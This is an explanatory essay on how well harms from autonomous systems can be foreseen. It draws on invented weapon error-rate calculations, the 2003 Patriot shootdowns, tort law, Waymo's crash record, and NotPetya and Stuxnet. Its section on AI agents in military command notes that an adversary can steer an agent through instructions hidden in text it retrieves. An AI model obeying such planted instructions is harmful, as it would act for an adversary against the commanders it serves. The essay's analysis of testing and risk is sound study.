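An invented calculation shows how much depends on the place. Every figure in it is made up, and none describes a real weapon. Suppose a weapon may operate over 100 square kilometres for two hours, and attacks anything that fits its target profile. Then

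expected wrong strikes = civilian objects sensed × chance of misidentifying each one

Suppose the chance of misidentification is one in a thousand.

| Place | Civilian objects sensed | Chance of misidentification | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| City | 30,000 | 0.001 | 30 |

The weapon, area, duration and software quality are the same in both rows. A commander should expect one mistake in 500 operations at sea, but 30 mistakes in a single operation in the city.

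The proportion of strikes that go wrong also changes. If the patch of sea contains one enemy warship and the weapon recognises it, about one strike in 500 will be a mistake. If the city contains ten enemy tanks and the weapon recognises them all, 30 of its 40 strikes will hit civilian objects. The proportion is higher in the city because there are far more buses to mistake for tanks, not because the weapon has become worse at telling them apart.

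To make the city as safe as the sea, the commander would have to shrink the area until the weapon sensed only two civilian objects. If the 30,000 objects are spread evenly, that area would be about 6,700 square metres, slightly less than a football pitch. Alternatively, the developer would have to reduce the software's error rate to one in 15 million.

A limit on the number of strikes, by contrast, caps the damage but does little to help the commander predict what the weapon will hit. If the weapon may strike only once before a person decides again, it cannot make 30 mistakes. But in the city it senses about 250 civilian objects a minute, so on average it will misidentify one after about four minutes. Unless a tank appears sooner, the one permitted strike will probably hit a civilian object.

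The formula is crude because it ignores bystanders near a lawful target and gives only an average. Real errors tend to come in groups. If the software mistakes one model of delivery van for a military vehicle, it will probably do so with every van of that model, so the commander might get no wrong strikes on one day and 200 on another.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

The error rate of 0.001 is the least reliable number in the calculation. Surveyors can estimate how many vehicles a city contains, but the error rate holds only under conditions like those of the tests.

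Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software misidentifies one object in 10,000 in clear air and one in 100 in haze, and that a tenth of the tests took place in haze. The average error rate is 0.00109, or about one in a thousand. That figure summarizes the tests accurately, but it is not the error rate on either a clear day or a hazy one. In the city, the commander should expect three wrong strikes on a clear day and 300 on a hazy day. The surroundings therefore affect both how many objects the weapon senses and how often it misidentifies them.

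The tests in this example at least included haze. Nobody has measured the rate for conditions that the testers never thought of, and it cannot be inferred from the average. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a later UNIDIR report on data problems in autonomous systems, concludes that such systems cannot always be expected to perform in the real world as they did in development, and that some of their failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A commander can be sure that such failures will occur without knowing which object will cause one.

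More testing helps only up to a point. By a standard statistical rule, a system that passes *n* independent trials without an error has, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below about 3/*n*. Three thousand flawless trials would support a rate of one in a thousand. Supporting the rate of one in 15 million needed in the city would take about 45 million, all of which would have to resemble the city on the day of the attack. Limiting a weapon to a narrow target profile in a plain setting, such as a ship's hull on open water, leaves fewer conditions to test, which the formula doesn't reflect, and so makes the measured rate more likely to hold.

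### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies the objects its radar tracks, much as a target profile does. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reported that the batteries' task in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

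A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when one of these batteries classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The best account is the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The classification criteria in the Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

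A further check, by transponder, could have saved the aircraft. A friendly aircraft's transponder replies to a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery's own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

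Caplin (2004), a British defence minister's statement to Parliament, says that the battery that misidentified the Tornado was following its self-defence rules of engagement, and that no single cause was to blame. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

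On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how people and the system worked together, written for the US Army Research Laboratory.

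The Defense Science Board looked at the shootdowns together and found the Patriot's software, displays and procedures "a poor match" for the war. The system's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties overhead. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy one. With about 60 batteries deployed, Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and at that volume, as in the invented city, even a very rare error was likely to happen.

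How bad the record looks depends on the denominator. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Hawley counts by engagement instead. US batteries engaged 11 targets, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, and a developer would probably quote the rate per sortie, but an officer deciding whether to trust a firing recommendation should care more about the rate per engagement.

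The surroundings were not the only problem. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, and that neither the software upgrades nor the training had fully corrected this. The case in which it mistook a fighter for a ballistic missile looks more like a fault in the machine than the Tornado case does. The Defense Science Board also warned that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The evidence for a mismatch with the surroundings is therefore strongest for the Tornado, where the inquiry could trace how an ordinary landing matched the system's broad profile.

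Having people at the controls did not prevent the Patriot's friendly fire either. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had atrophied. One Patriot commander described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

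Several of the remedies were meant to change the Patriot's surroundings. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, as well as more control for operators. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry asked for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning whenever the transponder failed. The corridors, checks and warnings would bring conditions in the air closer to the assumptions in the Patriot's software, even if nobody improved the software.

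### An enemy who rearranges the scene

Unlike the Tornado's crew, who were trying to be recognised, an enemy may be trying to make the weapon fail, which makes an error rate much less meaningful. A rate of one in a thousand applies when objects turn up without regard to how the weapon works, but an enemy who discovers which view of a lorry the software mistakes for a tank can present that view every time.

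The Harpy can hit the wrong target even when it works as its designers intended. If enemy troops put a transmitter that copies one of its listed radar signals on the roof of an apartment block, the Harpy will hit the building. The troops would be breaking the law by using civilians in this way, but the residents would still be in danger. The commander's belief that only enemy radars emit the listed signals would be correct only until the enemy had a reason to copy them.

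Boulanin and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could operate safely without direct supervision only if the place is known in advance and highly predictable or controllable, the situation is unambiguous, and the enemy has no chance to use decoys or false signals. Few battlefields meet all these conditions. A ship's gun firing at incoming missiles comes close, because few other things fly at a ship that fast, but an enemy can still send decoys first to use up the ammunition.

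People fall for decoys too, and armies have long fooled one another with dummy tanks. But a person who has just bombed a wooden tank becomes suspicious of the next one. Software that stays fixed during the attack will repeat the mistake, and so will every other copy of it. Letting the software learn during the attack would not solve this, because the enemy could then influence what it learns.

Some of the limits still help. An enemy needs time to notice a weapon and arrange a deception, and a ten-minute activation gives it less time than a two-day patrol. Some objects are also harder to imitate than others. It is much easier to copy a radio signal than to give a fishing boat the sonar signature of a submarine.

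### AI agents in military command

Armed forces are now buying AI agents for command and control, the work of planning and directing operations. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines what such testing could establish. It draws on interviews with a dozen experts and 240 testing practices extracted from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. It identifies eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie established methods, and concludes that AI agents weaken all eight.

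One assumption is that testers can divide a system's possible behaviour into classes and try an example from each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes two changes. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the second removes the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the first.

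Another assumption is that testers can specify the inputs. The Patriot processed whatever crossed its radar beam, but an agent also chooses where to look. In a naval scenario, the agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and decides which sensors to query to fill the gaps. If it queries different sensors under different test conditions, the tester can't tell whether the conditions or the choice of sensors caused a difference in the results. An agent may also follow instructions contained in text it retrieves, so an adversary can influence its behaviour as well as its information.

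The agents do not reliably repeat their behavior either. Each step depends on the one before, so small variations accumulate, and two staffs who give a planning agent the same problem may receive different plans. An agent with a memory also changes as it stores more material, even if nobody updates its software. A commander using these systems therefore lacks both kinds of predictability, and a tester who sees an odd result may struggle to tell which kind failed.

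Richard and colleagues infer all of this from how agents work and from public documents. They ran no tests of their own, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps. They think broad claims that a system is safe lack support, but that testers could defend narrower ones, for instance that an agent is fit for a particular role in a stated context. They call this a bounded mission envelope, and it resembles the operating envelope of a weapon.

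The model for a declared operating envelope comes from automated driving, where developers state the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work and then sample test scenarios from within them. Richard and colleagues see two obstacles to doing the same for military command. Developers can describe driving conditions fairly well in advance by weather, road type and speed, but a command agent works in a contested space that is hard to describe in the same way. It also faces adversaries to a degree that vehicles do not. The researchers suggest that future work could generate hostile test scenarios automatically from a declared envelope. That would give testers many more scenarios, but only of the kinds the declaration allowed for, and an enemy would have good reason to look for others.

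## How much must be foreseen: events, kinds of harm or rates

Nobody can list every failure that may happen inside an operating envelope. Whether that is a problem depends on what must be foreseeable, which could be particular events, kinds of harm or rates of harm.

A company that runs driverless taxis is unlikely to foresee a particular event, such as one of its taxis hitting a certain cyclist at a certain corner on Tuesday evening. It is more likely to foresee a kind of harm, such as a taxi turning across the path of a cyclist it has failed to detect. After enough driving, it may also know a rate, say one injured cyclist for every ten million miles, but still not who will be injured, where or when.

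These grades of foresight have different uses. A company that foresaw the event could cancel the trip. If it foresees only the kind of harm, it can add a sensor or make the taxis turn more slowly, but it can't tell how large the remaining risk is. If it knew the rate, it could judge the size of the risk and compare the taxis with human drivers, but it couldn't tell from the rate alone which precautions to take. It will also have no rate for any harm it didn't decide in advance to count.

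No serious rule requires anyone to foresee particular events in traffic or war. The ICRC's standard for autonomous weapons comes closest, because it requires every possible strike to be lawful. In accident cases, judges mostly ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, while engineers who assess driverless cars work mostly with rates.

### Burning oil and an exploding lamp

In 1951 the crew of the Wagon Mound, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where a repair company was welding. The company's manager stopped the work, asked whether the oil was dangerous, and restarted it after a reassuring answer. Two days later, molten metal fell from the wharf and lit floating cotton waste, which set the oil on fire, and the wharf burned.

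In *The Wagon Mound* (*Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, 1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil, which congealed on a company's slipways and later caught fire. The fouling did only slight damage, and the trial judge found that the crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn when spread on water. Under an English rule from 1921, careless people were liable for every direct consequence of their actions, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule and held that the damage had to be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". Fire was a different kind of damage from fouling, so the crew's carelessness about fouling did not make the fire foreseeable.

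Two years later Britain's highest court had to decide how closely the harm that occurred must match the harm that was foreseeable. On a November evening in 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with four paraffin lamps burning around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The younger one stumbled over it and knocked it into the hole. Paraffin escaped from the lamp, turned to vapour and exploded, with flames reaching 30 feet. The boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

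Experts considered this explanation improbable, and the Scottish courts dismissed the claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), all five judges in the House of Lords reversed that decision. They held that the workers should have foreseen that a child might play with a lamp and get burned, as the boy did. Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable", so the workers did not need to foresee exactly how the paraffin would ignite.

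The test therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In the Edinburgh case, the judges treated a spilled lamp and an explosion as two ways of causing burns. Soon afterwards, the English Court of Appeal considered a case in which a cover slipped into a bath of very hot liquid. The splash was foreseeable but hurt no one. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody had known was possible made the liquid erupt over a workman. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although both could be described as ways of being burned by hot liquid.

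Judges choose the description after the event, but a person setting limits has to choose it beforehand. A useful description points to a precaution. "Somebody may get hurt near the manhole" is too vague to do so. "A child may get hold of a lamp" suggests leaving a worker by the tent, which would have prevented the explosion even though nobody expected one. The best argument for requiring foresight only of kinds of harm is that the same precaution often covers many mechanisms, including some that nobody has thought of.

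The legal test largely ignores the size of the harm. In *Hughes*, Lord Reid said that a defendant is liable even if the damage is a good deal greater than was foreseeable. That may be fair to an injured child like the one in *Hughes*, but the test is a poor guide for someone who has to cap the total damage a system can do, because a forecast that correctly identifies the kind of harm can still be wrong about its size by a factor of a thousand.

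It is also unclear how likely a harm must be before it counts as foreseeable. The owners of two ships at the Sydney wharf brought a separate claim over the fire, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. On the evidence in that case, the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil ought to have known that it could catch fire, though only in exceptional circumstances. The judges held that the fire was foreseeable, because a reasonable person does not ignore a small but real risk that is easy to avoid. The two cases reached opposite answers about the same fire because the second trial judge had heard different evidence about what a ship's engineer should know.

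### Foreseeable misuse and strict liability

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a similar idea. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of normal use. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

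If a supplier intends its software to suggest whom to interview, it has to consider that busy staff may well reject everyone below the top ten without reading further. It does not have to foresee which employer will do so. Like the judges in *Hughes*, the legislators require foresight of a kind of behaviour, not of a particular event.

The definition's words about other systems require more foresight. A supplier can study how busy recruiters behave, but applicants may use AI systems to write their CVs, and other companies change those systems every few months. The definition also starts from an intended purpose, so it gives less guidance for a model that people use for almost anything.

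Courts have long applied strict liability to some dangerous activities, regardless of whether anybody was careless. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under its rule, people who bring onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes are liable if it does, however careful they were. The Privy Council expressly left this rule alone in *The Wagon Mound*.

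Strict liability under *Rylands* still requires some foreseeability. In 1993 the House of Lords considered a tannery whose spilled solvent had seeped through the ground into a water company's borehole over a mile away. It held that the kind of damage must be foreseeable, and that nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen this kind. An owner can therefore be liable for an escape the owner could not have foreseen, but only if people could have known what the substance would do once it escaped.

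The EU's new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer should have foreseen the harm. Foreseeability still matters in deciding whether the product was defective, because courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning after sale, and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect to it. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

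Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. This is harder than proving that a reasonable manufacturer would not have thought of the defect. For a learning system, the success of the defence may depend largely on whether "the defect" means the particular misbehaviour, which perhaps nobody could have discovered, or the general tendency to misbehave, which is well known.

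Strict liability allows a court to decide a case without asking what harm the defendant could have predicted. But it does not make harm more predictable, and anyone who sets limits in advance still needs to predict it.

### The operational design domain and the safe stop

Developers of driverless cars state the cars' limits as an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, hours, area) in which a car is designed to work. A domain might cover city streets with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour, by day and night, in anything up to moderate rain. The car must operate without a human driver in these conditions, but the developer makes no promises about how it will perform outside them.

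The car has to detect when it is about to leave its operating domain. This is easiest for limits on a map, because the car constantly computes its position and the route planner offers no route beyond the boundary. Weather is harder because it changes during a trip and moderate rain has no exact point at which it becomes heavy. The software estimates conditions from the car's sensors, for example from how much fog or rain scatters the laser scanner's beams, and staff can watch the forecast and call in the whole fleet. The software also monitors the car's equipment, since a dirty camera or a failed computer can put the car outside its domain even in clear weather.

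No sensor detects a situation that the developers never thought of. The software may pick up indirect signs, such as objects it cannot classify with confidence or road users who repeatedly act differently than it predicted. Without such signs, the car will keep driving as before.

When the car can't continue within its domain, it makes a safe stop, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. In cars that need a driver on standby, the software first prompts the driver to take over. A driverless taxi has to stop without a driver's help, ideally by pulling over to the kerb or into a car park. If the steering or the main computer has failed, it may have to brake in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. Remote staff can then send the software guidance, or a crew can come to collect the car.

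The safe stop works because stopping on a city street is usually fairly harmless, whereas an aircraft cannot simply stop. It also means that developers need not foresee every situation the car might be unable to handle, provided that the car detects the problem and that stopping is safe wherever it is.

### How many miles would prove a death rate

A self-driving car will sometimes crash even inside its operating domain, and nobody can list the crashes in advance. Developers instead try to show that crashes will be rare enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving it would take to show this.

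American drivers in 2013 were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or *p* = 0.0000000109 per mile. Imagine a driverless car exactly as dangerous as that. Its chance of covering one mile without a death is 1 − *p*, and its chance of covering *n* miles without one is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pn*</sup>

With enough miles, this chance falls to 5 per cent. A clean record over that distance would then be surprising for a car as dangerous as a human driver, and testers could reject that possibility with 95 per cent confidence. To find the distance, set the chance to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

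e<sup>−*pn*</sup> = 0.05

*pn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

This calculation uses the same 3 as the rule, mentioned earlier, that *n* flawless trials support an error rate below about 3/*n*. The confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the car is safe. If many fleets were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, one in 20 of them would still have a clean record over 275 million miles.

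A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur.

Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about four million miles without an injury would be enough. The worst harms are the rarest, so statistical evidence about them takes the longest to gather. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could never demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

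### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and it adds millions more each week. It has therefore reached the distance in the RAND calculation, but with passengers on board and other people on the road. The public took part in the trial that measured the rate, so the evidence came only after activation.

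The mileage does not prove what the formula would prove, either. The formula requires zero deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. That death counts even though the Waymo was stationary, because the human death rate includes people killed in stationary cars. The human rate also covers all American roads, including rural highways where Waymo has barely driven. Waymo says it still lacks the mileage for a separate comparison of deaths.

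Waymo's published comparison covers other crashes, on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The data on Waymo crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator. The data on human drivers' crashes come from police records for the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32 per cent of these crashes are never reported to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and others used a similar method earlier, over 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

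The cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were reduced by 95 per cent, to about three where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction was 96 per cent for injury crashes at intersections but only 48 per cent for rear-end injury crashes.

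The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads in which any company's automation was engaged, 22 per cent met that test, and Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates.

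| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Crashes counted | any reported injury | likely to be reported to police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The two comparisons agree in direction overall but differ considerably for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable ones. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though from a small sample. The two organizations counted different crashes over different periods, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much the result depends on which crashes and which human drivers are compared.

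IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but it criticizes the data. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, also wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. Waymo does cite some claims data, from a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

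The choice of which human drivers to compare against is also open to question. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder test, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way.

None of this is enough to overturn the main result that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do in the places and conditions where the cars have driven so far.

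### A power cut and a school bus

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

The cars were on permitted streets in permitted weather, so they had not obviously left their operational design domain. The developers had also foreseen dark traffic lights. The software was supposed to treat a dark intersection as a four-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But in some cases the software sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and the cars waited where they were.

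The developers had thus foreseen the kind of problem and had a workable answer for any one car, but they had not allowed for hundreds of cars needing the same staff at once. The safe stop has the same weakness. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but many at dark intersections make it harder for everyone else, including fire engines, to get through.

Hardly any of this affects the crash rate, which would include another driver hitting a stalled Waymo but not a delayed ambulance. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue more broadly in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

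The school-bus problem was more ordinary. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but sometimes then drove past while the lights were still flashing. The company said all affected cars had new software by 17 November 2025, and it formally recalled the fleet in December. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, gives the number of recalled vehicles as 3,067.

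In November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the new software had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). St-Pierre also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March.

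A stopped school bus is one of the most foreseeable things on an American road. Waymo's developers knew the rule and the kind of harm, and after the first reports they knew the exact fault, yet the cars apparently kept passing stopped buses illegally. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. If, hypothetically, one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, a fleet could pass stopped buses hundreds of times and still have an excellent crash record. In this case the violations were a better warning than the crashes, and school districts noticed them because they were already watching for drivers who passed their buses.

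### Similar trials, stable conditions and countable harms

A crash rate, like a weapon's error rate, holds only in conditions like those that produced it. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*) argued that the miles in the RAND figures count only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers do, and equally often.

The mixture of conditions matters too, as it did for the weapon tested partly in haze. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes adding probabilities to the operational design domain. Developers would state how often it rains or gets dark and how such conditions depend on one another, then draw test cases in those proportions. This suits a railway line, Wiesbrock's main example, because somebody can survey the track and consult weather records. But test cases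 in realistic proportions contain very few rare situations, so testers who also want to find dangerous faults need a second set of tests designed to find them.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls once in 1,000 days. If the cars stall independently, about one a day will need help, and a small crew can deal with it. If a shared cause stalls them all together once in 1,000 days, the rate per car is the same, but the city has 1,000 stranded cars on one afternoon. Three years of records might include one such day or none. Millions of miles then provide only a handful of trials for shared failures, and the San Francisco power cut was one of them.

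Conditions also have to stay stable. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where it drives, but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so even human crash rates depend on place. Waymo's cities so far have had no appreciable snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. The software changes too. Waymo combines the miles from all its past versions because separating them would leave too few for reliable statistics. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service to date, but the next trip will use the newest version, which has the shortest record. Waymo relies on separate tests before release to show that the new version is no worse.

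Finally, someone has to be able to count both the harms and the occasions on which they could have happened. Crashes are easy to count because they leave damage, police reports and insurance claims, and the cars record their own mileage. For the 25 school-bus violations, there is no comparable record of how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. Unless Waymo or the schools work that out, NHTSA can't tell from the violations alone whether the new software reduced the failure rate, because a growing fleet also meets more buses.

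Adding harms together makes sense only if they are roughly the same size. A car crash rarely kills more than a few people, so a fleet with half as many crashes does about half as much damage. But if one failure in a million could do more damage than all the others combined, a hundred thousand trials would probably not include it, and their average would greatly understate the expected harm.

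## Programs with narrow limits and wide effects

A car crash does most of its harm at the scene, so a developer who limits where a car may drive also limits where it can hurt people. The same is roughly true of a shell, because blast and fragments lose force with distance. But limiting where a program may operate on a network or in a market often doesn't limit where it can do harm.

Limits can apply to a program's actions, such as which files it may change or how many orders it may send, or to the effects of those actions, such as how many computers stop working or how far a price falls. A program can check a limit on its actions before each step. To enforce a limit on effects, somebody has to predict the results or measure them quickly enough to intervene. The usual limits in an operating envelope, on targets, area, duration and number of strikes, are limits on actions. They keep the effects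 small only if the effects don't spread far beyond the actions themselves.

### NotPetya

NotPetya was malicious software that made computers unusable. It entered its first victims' networks in June 2017 through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. This starting point was fairly narrow, since a company had little reason to install M.E.Doc unless it did business there. But many companies that used it belonged to international groups whose Ukrainian offices shared a network with offices abroad. NotPetya spread along these connections and made computers in other countries unusable too.

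The Danish shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers, and Fortune (2018) put the cost at up to $300 million. CNN (2018) also lists the drugmaker Merck, the delivery company FedEx, the food company Mondelez and the advertising group WPP among the victims. FedEx estimated its costs at about $400 million, and Merck later claimed losses of about $1.4 billion in a dispute with its insurers.

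In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and said the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage" across Europe, Asia and the Americas, but gave no total. Russia denied responsibility, according to VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack*. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed to Wired an official estimate of more than $10 billion. Maersk, FedEx and Merck lost about $2.1 billion combined, so most of the official total depends on estimates of other victims' losses.

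Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET for the claim that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, but ESET's original estimate was of infections. If that estimate is right, most infections were in Ukraine, though the fifth elsewhere included some of the largest losses. The White House described the attack as part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine. Its planners may have expected the accounting software to keep most of the damage there, or they may not have cared whether it spread further.

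The harm also spread to things that NotPetya could not infect. Axios reports that ports closed around the world, because terminal staff without working computers could not tell which container belonged on which ship. Merck had to borrow doses of a vaccine from a US government stockpile, partly because the attack had stopped production. The attackers could not have predicted the vaccine shortage even from an exact count of infected computers.

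### Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. It was probably built to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, and press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. It also spread far beyond the few machines it first infected. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* reports Symantec's finding that more than 100,000 infections by September 2010 traced back to ten computers.

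Almost none of those infections did physical damage, because Stuxnet sabotaged equipment only if it found a particular combination of devices and settings. The security company Symantec found that it required a certain model of industrial controller and frequency converters from specific vendors. Factories widely use frequency converters to control motor speed, but these had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, which few industrial processes need. On computers without this equipment, Stuxnet could still copy itself.

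The condition may have been narrower still. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, compared the code with what it knew of the plant. According to its report, reposted on Seenthis, one part of the code described an arrangement that appeared to match exactly how Iran had set up its centrifuges at Natanz.

In weapons terms, Stuxnet had an extremely detailed target profile. An enemy can copy the radar signals in the Harpy's profile, but a factory was very unlikely to match Stuxnet's profile by accident, because it would have to match in several respects at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that one infected computer in 100 was connected to the right controller, one in 100 of those controllers ran the right converters, and one in 100 of those converters ran fast enough. Only one infected computer in a million would meet all three conditions, so among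 100,000 infected computers the attackers should expect 0.1 wrong targets.

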